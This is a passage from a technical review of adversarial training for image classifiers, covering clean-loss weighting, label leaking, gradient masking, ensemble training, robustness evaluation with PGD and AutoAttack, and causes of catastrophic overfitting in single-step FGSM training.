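In *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020), Wang, Chen and colleagues built a network that takes the loss weight as an input. For comparison, they trained a separate ordinary network at each of several fixed weights. Kundu and colleagues and Xue and colleagues trained similar baselines for their own methods. The table converts all of these weights to α.

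| Baselines from | Datasets | Training attack, ε = 8/255 | Clean weights α | Test attacks include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, SVHN, STL-10 | PGD-7 | 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0 | PGD-7; also PGD-20 on SVHN |
| Kundu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, SVHN, STL-10 | PGD-7 | 1, 0.8, 0.3, 0 | PGD-7; also a variant of AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 |
| Xue and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | PGD |

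SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 has fewer training images than CIFAR-10 but at a higher resolution. The three groups plotted nearly all their baseline results without giving the numbers. In the plots from Wang and colleagues, as α rises from 0 to 1, the baselines go from high robust accuracy and low clean accuracy to low robust accuracy and high clean accuracy. The theorem in the previous section predicts the same direction of change for the training losses.

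The text by Wang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the fixed-weight network's clean accuracy at α = 0.9. They trained a version of their adjustable network only on settings with some adversarial weight, and it matched the fixed-weight networks on CIFAR-10 to within half a point. Its highest clean accuracy was 91.5%. If it reached that figure at α = 0.9, the highest clean weight in its training, then the fixed-weight network's clean accuracy there was about 91% to 92%.

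The means and variances stored in the last batch normalisation layer of the fixed-weight CIFAR-10 networks differed greatly between α = 1 and α = 0.9 but largely overlapped for all weights from 0.9 down to 0. Adding a small adversarial share therefore seems to change the network's internal activations more than any later increase does. This pattern resembles the ImageNet sweep, although similar activation statistics don't guarantee similar accuracy.

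Xue and colleagues gave exact figures for α = 0.5. A ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, reached 82.4% accuracy on clean images, 47.0% under PGD and 40.0% under AutoPGD, which adjusts PGD's step size automatically. Their PGD results need some caution because a deeper network, ResNet-34, reached 59.7% under PGD but only 53.3% under FGSM with the same budget, and a well-tuned PGD attack should do at least as much damage as a single step. AutoPGD reduced the ResNet-34's accuracy to 44.2%. They also plotted trade-off curves for the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, with AutoAttack among the tests.

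### When clean images reduce robustness

The weight had a much larger effect on robust accuracy in a sweep on ImageNet. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) reports training a 152-layer ResNet with a 30-step PGD attack at ε = 16/255. The sweep started with equal numbers of clean and perturbed images (α = 0.5), then removed 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the clean ones. If every remaining image counts equally, these steps correspond to α ≈ 0.44, 0.38, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.

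Under a 2,000-step PGD attack, the networks' accuracy was 20.9% at α = 0.5 and 39.2% at α = 0, where training used no clean images. Removing only some of the clean images also improved robustness significantly. The attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake, so accuracy under an untargeted attack would probably have been lower.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) had reached the opposite conclusion. It trained on an equal mix of clean and PGD examples because this performed better than PGD examples alone, and it noted that the mix helped maintain clean accuracy. The number of attack steps may explain the disagreement. Xie and Yuille retrained a network with the paper's full method, which also penalizes differences between the class scores for an image and its perturbed version. Using the original training settings, they measured 38.1% accuracy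 under 10-step PGD but only 2.1% under 2000-step PGD.

Xie and Yuille traced the drop in robustness from training on clean images to batch normalisation. Clean and perturbed images produce activations with different means and variances, but a shared normalisation layer uses one set of statistics for both. Giving each kind of image its own normalisation layers raised accuracy under PGD-2000 at α = 0.5 from 20.9% to 38.3%, nearly the same as training without clean images.

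The strength of the training attack made a large difference to the mixed network, as the following accuracies under PGD-2000 show.

| Attack steps in training | α = 0 | α = 0.5, shared normalisation | α = 0.5, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 31.2% |

With five attack steps, mixing in clean images under shared normalisation removed all the measured robustness. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended putting clean and adversarial images in the same batch, but had judged robustness mainly with single-step attacks, which would not reveal this failure.

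Clean accuracy also fell much more than in the single-step sweep, with training at α = 0 reducing it from 78.9% to 62.3%. Much of that loss seems to come from normalisation too, because retraining only the normalisation layers on clean images brought clean accuracy back to 73%. Xie and Yuille didn't say how much robustness the network kept afterwards. With separate normalisation layers, α = 0.5 gave 79.3% clean accuracy through the clean layers and 64.4% through the adversarial ones. To get both the higher clean accuracy and the robustness, a user has to know which inputs an attacker has changed.

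Group normalisation avoids this choice by computing statistics separately for each image. With it, training at α = 0.5 gave 67.5% clean accuracy and 39.0% accuracy under PGD-2000. Clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher than for the original network at α = 0, and robustness was almost the same. But group normalisation may itself have improved clean accuracy, and Xie and Yuille gave no result for it at α = 0, so the gain can't be attributed to the weight alone.

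Greater depth also helped. At α = 0, a 638-layer network was more robust than the 152-layer network and reached 68.7% clean accuracy, about 6 points higher. This gain is much better evidence than the 0.2-point change in Inception v3 that a larger network can reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training.

Training on clean images as well as perturbed ones does not always harm robustness. Xie and Yuille found that mixed training with ordinary batch normalisation remained robust at ε = 8/255, and they cited similar results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) gives another example from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. Networks trained on batches of 128 clean images and 128 images perturbed by a seven-step attack were competitive with a network trained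 on perturbed images alone.

### Single-step training under strong attacks

None of these sweeps tests single-step training with a strong attack. A limited search found no sweep of α for FGSM training under AutoAttack, and no sweep from 2025 or 2026 for either kind of training. Recent papers on single-step training use AutoAttack, but they compare methods, datasets and budgets instead of weights. For example, Teymourian and colleagues measured 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack for their own single-step method on ImageNet-100 at ε = 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues measured 76.1% on the full ImageNet at the same budget, with their single-step attack and k = 16. The datasets and networks differ, but the difference in test attacks probably explains most of the gap.

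Varying the budget ε is the closest substitute for varying the weight, since ε and 1 − α have the same effect on the objective to first order. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* gives results for FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a wide 28-layer network.

| Budget ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% | 74.72% |
| 4/255 | 87.86% | 61.58% |
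| 8/255 | 84.89% | 0.00% |

The first-order argument implies that a network trained at α = 0.5 with ε = 8/255 should resemble the one in the 4/255 row. It might then avoid the collapse at 8/255, although it would still have to withstand an attack twice as large as 4/255. Xie and Yuille's ImageNet results suggest the opposite, because their mixed network lost robustness fastest as the training attack became weaker, and FGSM is weaker still than a five-step attack. But their result depended on shared batch normalisation and a budget of 16/255, and the first-order argument ignores the curvature that matters at 8/255, so neither is enough to predict how α = 0.5 would affect FGSM training on CIFAR-10.

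## Why can a network pass the single-step attack without being robust?

Training on FGSM can produce a network that classifies attacked images better than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with FGSM perturbations and measured 76.6% accuracy on clean images and 88.7% on images attacked with FGSM at ε = 8/255. A worst-case attacker could never raise accuracy, because it can always leave the images unchanged, so the 12-point gain means that something is wrong with the attack.

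### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss for the true label, so the perturbation depends on the label as well as the image. A single signed step is also simple and predictable. They believed that a network trained on many such perturbations can learn to recognise the pattern for each class and infer the label from it.

By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an image perturbed using the true label but misclassifies the same image when it is perturbed without using that label. The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014 also leaked labels, on 79 of 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused many more errors than the leaks removed.

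The remedy is to compute the perturbation without the true label. For training, Kurakin and colleagues recommended stepping towards the least likely class or a random one. Networks trained this way reached 76.2% and 76.5% accuracy, respectively, under FGSM at ε = 8/255, almost the same as their clean accuracy. Stepping away from the predicted class also avoids the true label, but training on that attack gave only 40.9% under FGSM. An undefended network reached 37.9%, and one trained on FGSM reached 85.3%. This supports the label explanation, since the predicted-class attack and FGSM compute the same perturbation whenever the prediction is right.

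Leaked labels may not be the whole cause. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even when the attack never used the true labels. It found that the loss gradients at clean and perturbed images were slightly negatively correlated for some small budgets, and suggested that a step along the clean gradient could then lower the loss. If so, the effect comes from the shape of the loss near the image, and keeping the true label out of the attack would not fix it.

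### The same attack in smaller steps

The least-likely-class network looked robust until Kurakin and colleagues repeated the attack in small steps. At each step they moved each pixel by one brightness level, then recomputed the gradient. The attack took ten steps at ε = 8/255. The table compares the results with those of an undefended network.

| Budget ε | Adversarially trained, single-step attack | Adversarially trained, iterative attack | Undefended, iterative attack |
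|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 73.5% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| 4/255 | 74.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 8/255 | 74.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 16/255 | 73.9% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

At ε = 8/255, adversarial training raised accuracy under the iterative attack by only 1.2 points. Under an iterative attack that used the true label, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the undefended one at every budget. At 8/255, for example, its accuracy was 23.5%, compared with 26.4% for the undefended network.

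Kurakin and colleagues still saw some protection against attackers who cannot access the network's weights. Such an attacker can compute perturbations on another network and hope they transfer. Among perturbations that fooled the network they were computed on, 47% to 59% of those from FGSM also fooled another network, compared with only 9% to 15% of those from the iterative least-likely-class attack. So the attacks that transferred best were the kind that adversarial training seemed to stop.

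### Gradient masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this protection was much weaker than it seemed. The network trained on least-likely-class steps had 73.4% accuracy against single-step perturbations computed on the network itself, but 63.7% against those computed on an undefended Inception v4, which an attacker can use without access to the trained network's weights.

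Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to single-step training having two very different kinds of solution. In one, no perturbation in the ε-box causes a high loss. In the other, damaging perturbations exist, but the loss curves so sharply near each training input that a single gradient points away from them. Tramèr and colleagues called the second kind a degenerate minimum. It is a case of gradient masking, in which the input gradients stop pointing to damaging perturbations that still exist.

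A network with one input value is enough to show how this works. Let ε = 1, and suppose that changing the input by t gives the correct class a margin of

M(t) = 1 − 0.2t − 0.5t² + 1.7t³.

The network is correct when the margin M is positive, and its loss is log(1 + exp(−M)). At t = 0 the margin has slope −0.2, so FGSM increases t to lower it. But the margin starts rising again before the step ends.

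| Change t | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean input) | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| +1 (FGSM) | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| −1 (worst case) | −1.0 | 1.313 |

The FGSM step increases the margin, while a step in the opposite direction would have caused an error. PGD with small steps from the clean input also fails to find this error, because it stops at a shallow local minimum near t = 0.32, where the margin is still 0.94.

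Tramèr and colleagues looked for this kind of curvature in the ImageNet network. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack reached an average of 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained version. The cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the two were almost perpendicular.

The average norm of the input gradients was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one. A first-order approximation of the mixed objective predicts the opposite, because it penalises large input gradients. The network apparently lowered its adversarial loss through curvature, which the approximation ignores.

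Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the network had simply become good at resisting one particular attack by trying its perturbations on other networks. An undefended Inception v4 had 68.9% accuracy on single-step perturbations computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 60.8% on those from an ordinary Inception v3. The adversarially trained network's perturbations were weaker even against a network that had never been trained to resist them.

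If the misleading curvature is confined to a small region around the image, an attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this by moving every pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, then taking a signed gradient step with the remaining ε/2. In the one-value example, the gradient step reaches −1 and causes an error if the random move lands on t = −0.5, but it returns to 0 and fails if the move lands on +0.5. The attack therefore succeeds half the time and still computes only one gradient.

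The table shows accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 16/256. All three attacks aim for the least likely class.

| Network | Single step | Random step, then single step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 30.4% | 20.0% | 13.7% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 73.4% | 35.2% | 41.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 49.3% | 43.7% | 30.1% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial training | 78.6% | 62.5% | 58.4% |

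Starting the attack with a random step removed half of the adversarially trained Inception v3's measured robustness. A random first step helped the attacker more than a gradient first step against this network, but two gradient steps did more damage to the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2.

Avoiding the true label does not prevent masking. The Inception networks had trained on least-likely-class steps, and Tramèr and colleagues used the predicted class in further experiments on MNIST. In those experiments, adversarial training reduced the share of the iterative attack's loss that FGSM reached from 17% to 0% in one convolutional network and from 25% to 0% in another. In a fully connected network that stayed close to linear, the share fell from 49% to 16%. This fits the explanation, since a nearly linear network has little curvature that could mislead the attack.

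Adding the random step during training did not solve the problem either. An MNIST network trained this way had over 90% accuracy under the random-step attack but only 18.0% under PGD-20. Wong and colleagues later trained robust networks with a different random start and step size.

### Perturbations from other networks

The degenerate minimum exists because the network's weights determine how strong its training attack is. Tramèr and colleagues addressed this with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the perturbations from other trained networks whose weights stay fixed. The network in training cannot weaken those perturbations by changing its own weights. For each batch, the procedure randomly chooses either the network in training or one of the fixed networks, then replaces half of the images with versions perturbed using that network.

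The last column below gives the lowest accuracy under 20 attacks transferred from networks that played no part in training.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Own single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
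| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Ensemble training made the networks more resistant to transferred attacks and less resistant to single-step attacks computed on the networks themselves. It also reduced masking. When the ensemble had three fixed networks, the single-step attack on Inception v3 reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss, close to the 19% for ordinary training.

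Yet the ensemble-trained networks did no better than the adversarially trained ones against iterative or random-step attacks by someone with access to their weights. Less masking makes the gradients more informative, which helps both the attacker and the training procedure, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of damaging perturbations.

### Why the weight cannot fix a weak attack

Tramèr and colleagues described the two solutions for training on perturbed inputs alone, but the argument extends to the mixed objective. At either solution, a sufficiently flexible network can make both the clean loss and the single-step loss nearly zero. The mixed loss is then also nearly zero for every α, so it cannot be used to distinguish a robust network from a masked one.

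In the one-value example, the mixed loss is 0.220 at α = 0.5 and 0.127 at α = 0, while the worst-case loss is 1.313 in both cases. The adversarial term should penalise damage from the attack, but giving it more weight lowers the mixed loss here because this network's adversarial loss is lower than its clean loss.

The clean loss offers little protection because it constrains the network only at the unperturbed input. Giving the adversarial loss a small weight is not a reliable safeguard either. With the settings Kurakin and colleagues gave for their main experiments, the adversarial loss had only about 23% of the weight, and the resulting network already showed gradient masking. A larger adversarial weight improves robustness only while the attack stays strong, a condition the ImageNet weight sweep could not test.

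### Min-max training without a clean term

Mądry and colleagues used the min-max objective to address the problem. If the highest loss in the ε-box is close to zero, no allowed perturbation can fool the network, whereas a low loss under FGSM gives no such guarantee. They estimated the maximum on CIFAR-10 using PGD with seven steps of 2/255 from a random start, with ε = 8/255.

Min-max training replaces every training input with its perturbed version, so the weight on the clean loss, α, is 0. The objective needs no separate clean term because the worst-case loss is never smaller than the clean loss. Adding one would also mean optimising something other than the worst-case loss.

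Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights at the worst perturbation, but it does not strictly apply to these networks. It requires a continuously differentiable loss, which ReLU units and other common components do not give, and an exact maximiser, which PGD only approximates. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the adversarial training loss fell steadily.

The following results are for their wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255.

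| Training inputs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network is more accurate under FGSM attack than on clean images, a sign of label leaking, and has no measured robustness to PGD. Both adversarial rows use α = 0, so the comparison separates the effect of the training attack from that of the loss weight. Mądry and colleagues noted that FGSM can still be a reasonable training attack at small budgets, where the loss is often linear enough that FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

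Training without a clean loss term can fail when the network is too small. On MNIST, small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every input, even though ordinary training made them accurate. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that network size might also explain their failure with iterative training on ImageNet.

The stronger attack also takes much more computation. Wong and colleagues report that the original PGD-7 training on CIFAR-10 took 4,966 minutes, while their FGSM training took about 12. Most of that difference comes from faster training techniques. With the same techniques, PGD-7 took 69 minutes, between five and six times as long as FGSM.

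### Testing for masking

A claim of robustness now requires testing against at least a multi-step attack, and researchers usually check that adding steps does not lower accuracy further. For example, *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes reusing old adversarial examples in training, reports 52.23% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 52.10% under 1,000. The small difference suggests that PGD had converged, but not necessarily to the worst perturbations, since an attack stuck in a dip like the one at t = 0.32 also stops improving. The paper therefore also varied the number of random restarts and ran AutoAttack.

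Even a network trained against PGD can mask its gradients. When Mądry and colleagues used PGD to attack their MNIST network with perturbations limited in Euclidean length, they found almost no adversarial examples, even when the perturbations were large enough to change what digit a person would see. An early version of their paper interpreted this as significant resistance. The later version reports that the network was much more vulnerable to an attack that doesn't use gradients, and suggests that first-layer filters, which had learned to threshold the pixels, were masking the gradient.

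Masking can also come from rounding. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

−(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i,

where z_i is the score of class i, p_i is its probability, y is the true class, and the sum runs over the other classes. If the network is so confident that p_y rounds to 1, every term is zero and PGD cannot move. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single prediction. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in which almost all the gradient entries were zero, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

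To address this, AutoAttack also uses a loss that divides the gap between the top scores by another gap between scores, so that constant factors cancel. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found the same fault, zero gradients, in two classifiers trained on voting data, traced it to limited numerical precision, and overcame it with a modified version of this loss.

AutoAttack includes the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so gradient masking alone cannot stop it. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Another check that takes little computation is an attack transferred from an undefended network. If it does more damage than an attack on the network's own gradients, those gradients are misleading. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training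 data privacy* cites a 2019 checklist that also calls for adaptive attacks, which target the particular defence.

These checks have not settled how to evaluate robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature with an accompanying testing tool, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that TRADES can mask gradients at some settings of the batch size, the learning rate and the weight of its robustness penalty. Testing a network trained with one weight therefore does not show whether a network trained with a different weight is robust.

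## What is catastrophic overfitting, and what causes it?

In the early epochs, a network trained on single-step FGSM perturbations usually becomes partly robust to multi-step attacks. Then, often within one epoch, it loses nearly all of that robustness, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting and found that small changes to the training attack determine whether it happens.

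### The random start

Wong and colleagues computed the attack gradient at a random point in the ε-box instead of at the clean input. For each input value they drew a starting change η uniformly between −ε and ε, took one signed step, and clipped the total change to the budget:

δ = clip(η + s · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y))).

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. All the networks were trained only on perturbed images (α = 0), and the test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. The two middle columns are calculated from the formula, without accounting for the limits of the pixel range.

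| Start | Step size s | Input values changed by the full ε | Root-mean-square change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 8/255 | 100% | 8.0/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 50% | 6.5/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 62.5% | 7.1/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 100% | 8.0/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

A step of 16/255 is as wide as the whole box, so from any starting point it moves an input value to the edge or past it, and clipping then leaves a change of exactly ε. In both the first and last rows, every perturbation is therefore at a corner of the box, where its Euclidean length is the greatest the budget allows. In the two successful rows, many changes are smaller than ε.

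Starting from the previous batch's perturbation, which is unrelated to the current images, gave 42.37%, so the start does not have to be random. Multi-step training with PGD-7 and the same training techniques reached 50.69%, less than five points above the best single-step version.

Accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so Wong and colleagues also verified two small MNIST networks exactly, using an optimisation method that determines for each digit whether any allowed perturbation changes the label. At ε = 0.1, 96.8% of the digits were provably safe for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Single-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least in small networks on an easy dataset.

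The random start that Tramèr and colleagues tried earlier was more restricted, because it left the perturbation of every pixel at −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong and colleagues repeated that version ten times on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and measured an average robust accuracy of 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. This spread suggests that only some runs collapsed. With a uniform start and a full step, the average was 86.21% and the standard deviation was 0.75 points.

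### The collapse, by epoch and by batch

The word "overfitting" is slightly misleading here, because the network has fitted one attack at the expense of others rather than memorised the training images at the expense of new ones. Wong and colleagues defined the failure by a sudden drop in PGD accuracy to 0% on the training data itself. Robust overfitting is a separate problem that also affects multi-step training. Robust accuracy on test images declines slowly while it keeps improving on the training images. In an example from *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), robust test accuracy fell from 47.8% at its best to 42.5% at the end of training.

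In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained with FGSM abruptly loses its accuracy under PGD while its accuracy under FGSM rises. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been a good substitute for the stronger PGD attack, and the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%.

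Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment and saved the network every 100 batches. The collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. These are the measurements from two consecutive saved versions of one network.

| Measurement | Before the collapse | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
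| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |

By then, the training attack no longer moved images towards the perturbations that PGD finds. In versions of the model saved every 25 batches, the steep part of the fall lasted only 75 batches. There was a short warning in the 200 to 300 batches before that, when the cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 while accuracy under PGD-10 held up. Statistics taken once per epoch did not reliably show any warning.

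Images did not all lose their robustness at the same time. Pan tracked 1,000 validation images, and 16% of those that had been robust failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The correct class had tended to lead by a smaller margin on these early failures in the healthy network. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a partly similar order (rank correlation 0.48).

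A weak multi-step attack can miss the collapse. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 succeeded on most images. Chance also strongly influences which runs collapse. About half the CIFAR-10 runs of Pan's single-step method collapsed without a safeguard, and adding measurements during training changed which runs collapsed because the measurements used some of the random numbers.

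### Corners or length

Wong and colleagues attributed catastrophic overfitting to training only on perturbations that change each pixel by exactly ε. They argued that the network may then learn to resist only changes of that size. In collapsed networks, PGD tended to find perturbations with many values between zero and ε, whereas in a robust network most of the changes were close to ε.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD-10 perturbations moved to the corners of the box. The networks did not collapse, and they reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Since the experiment changed only where the perturbations ended up, it is good causal evidence that training on corners is not enough to cause the failure. The failure depends on whether the attack finds a damaging corner.

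They proposed that the random start helps by making perturbations shorter. For a step size between 0 and 2ε, the root-mean-square change per input value is

√(ε²/3 + s²/2 − s³/(6ε)),

which equals ε at s = 2ε and is smaller at every other step size in the range. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, so a shorter step should be more accurate. Consistent with this, FGSM from the clean input with s = 7/255 did about as well as the random start with s = 10/255, at 45.35% and 45.60%. Ordinary FGSM with s = 8/255 reached 36.35%. However, all three figures come from runs stopped early, before a collapse could ruin them, so the comparison doesn't show directly that a shorter step prevents one.

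Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation either. The failed MNIST version from Tramèr and colleagues moves about half the pixels by ε and leaves the rest unchanged, for a root-mean-square change of 0.71ε. The successful version with a uniform start and a full step makes a larger change, 0.82ε. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) also points to a later method that avoids the collapse with larger perturbations than ordinary FGSM uses.

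The random start at least delays the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, it raised the largest ε at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. But in their one ImageNet run at ε = 6/255, training with the random start collapsed after three epochs, and plain FGSM training did not.

### Why the single step stops working

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the input gradient is the same everywhere in the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by what they call gradient alignment:

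average of cos(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), ∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y)), with η uniform in the ε-box.

The cosine similarity between loss gradients at nearby points equals one if the loss is linear inside the box of allowed perturbations, and is close to zero when the gradients are almost perpendicular. In one ResNet-18 experiment, it was about 0.85 at initialisation and fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch when catastrophic overfitting occurred.

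Catastrophic overfitting also occurred in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer and four filters, trained at ε = 10/255. One filter became a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and its weights grew much larger than the other filters' weights. On clean images, its output was negative almost everywhere, so the ReLU units after it were mostly off. A small amount of random noise switched nearly half of these units on.

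This is enough to destroy gradient alignment. If a network has a single filter, the input gradient at each patch of the image is a multiple of that filter where the unit is on and zero where it is off. Suppose all patches count equally and noise raises the share of active units from 2% to 50%. The clean and noisy gradients are then both nonzero on at most 2% of the patches, so their cosine cannot exceed √(0.02/0.5) = 0.2.

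Setting the Laplace filter to zero raised the small network's gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. One filter therefore caused most of the local nonlinearity, but this doesn't explain why training produced the filter. The same kind of intervention does not work in deep networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find the responsible filters in their deep networks. When Pan restored the one fifth of weight tensors that accounted for most of the change, PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network.

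The theory explains why single-step training works well at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a wide one-layer convolutional network with random initial weights has gradient alignment of at least 0.5, whatever the perturbation budget. The conditions under which FGSM fails therefore develop during training.

Another group of studies describes the same change through the decision boundary. *Understanding catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training*, by Kim, Lee and Lee, is the origin of this account. As *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) summarises it, a collapsed network can withstand a perturbation of the maximum size but fail under a smaller one. A network with a single input value shows how. Let ε = 1, and let the margin of the correct class after a change of t be

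M(t) = 1 − 5t + 5t².

The margin falls as t increases from 0, so FGSM steps in a damaging direction. At t = 0.5, the margin is −0.25 and the prediction is wrong. But FGSM skips this vulnerable region by taking the full step to t = 1, where the margin is 1 again, as on the clean input.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that in networks that had collapsed during training, small perturbations did more harm than large ones, the reverse of what happens in a robust network. The paper suggests that new decision boundaries form around the perturbed training points, so that the network classifies those points correctly. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) forced a collapse by raising the step size to 14/255 and likewise found that the loss peaked in the middle of the perturbation budget.

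These pictures show what the failure looks like, but they are correlational because they compare networks before and after the failure without changing a suspected cause. The boundary also may not bend the same way every time. If every collapsed network were vulnerable at intermediate points along the attack direction, Pan's three-step attack should have found some of those points at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but it almost always failed. However, the attack recomputes the gradient after each step, so it may have left that direction.

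*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* went further by training separate networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with different gradient sizes. As the step size increased, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. The experiment intervened on the training data, but images with large gradients probably differ in other ways too, so gradient size itself may not explain the earlier collapse. They may be mostly the images that failed first in Pan's experiment, because cross-entropy tends to have a larger gradient when the correct class has a smaller lead.

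### What the network relies on afterwards

Loss of linearity explains how the attack fails, but not why a network that was becoming robust becomes so nonlinear. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suspected that the collapse is a shortcut in which the network returns to features that are easy to learn but not robust, and its nonlinearity prevents the training attack from exposing this.

They tested the idea by adding a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, changing each pixel by β. Each class had its own pattern, so the pattern identified the class perfectly on clean images, but an attacker with a budget close to β could largely cancel it. They then ran FGSM training on these images at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original images did not collapse.

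- When β was far below ε, the network ignored the pattern and became about as robust as before.
- When β was far above ε, the pattern alone was enough for robust classification.
- When β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

The effect also appeared on CIFAR-100, SVHN and two higher-resolution datasets, in a larger network, and for perturbations bounded in Euclidean norm. Because changing only the data produced the effect, this is the clearest causal evidence of what causes the collapse. A useful feature that is not robust enough by itself can trigger it.

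Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained networks with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255. To see which information each network used, they tested it on the patterned images, the original images, and images carrying the pattern of a wrong class. The PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the picture, while the ordinarily trained network used only the pattern. The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until it collapsed at about epoch 8. After that, it behaved like the ordinarily trained one and could no longer classify the original images well.

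This experiment shows that such features can cause a collapse, but not that they cause every collapse on unaltered images, where nobody knows in advance which features are robust. Still, CIFAR-10 presumably contains many natural features of intermediate strength, and clean accuracy rises at the moment of collapse, as one would expect if the network started using them.

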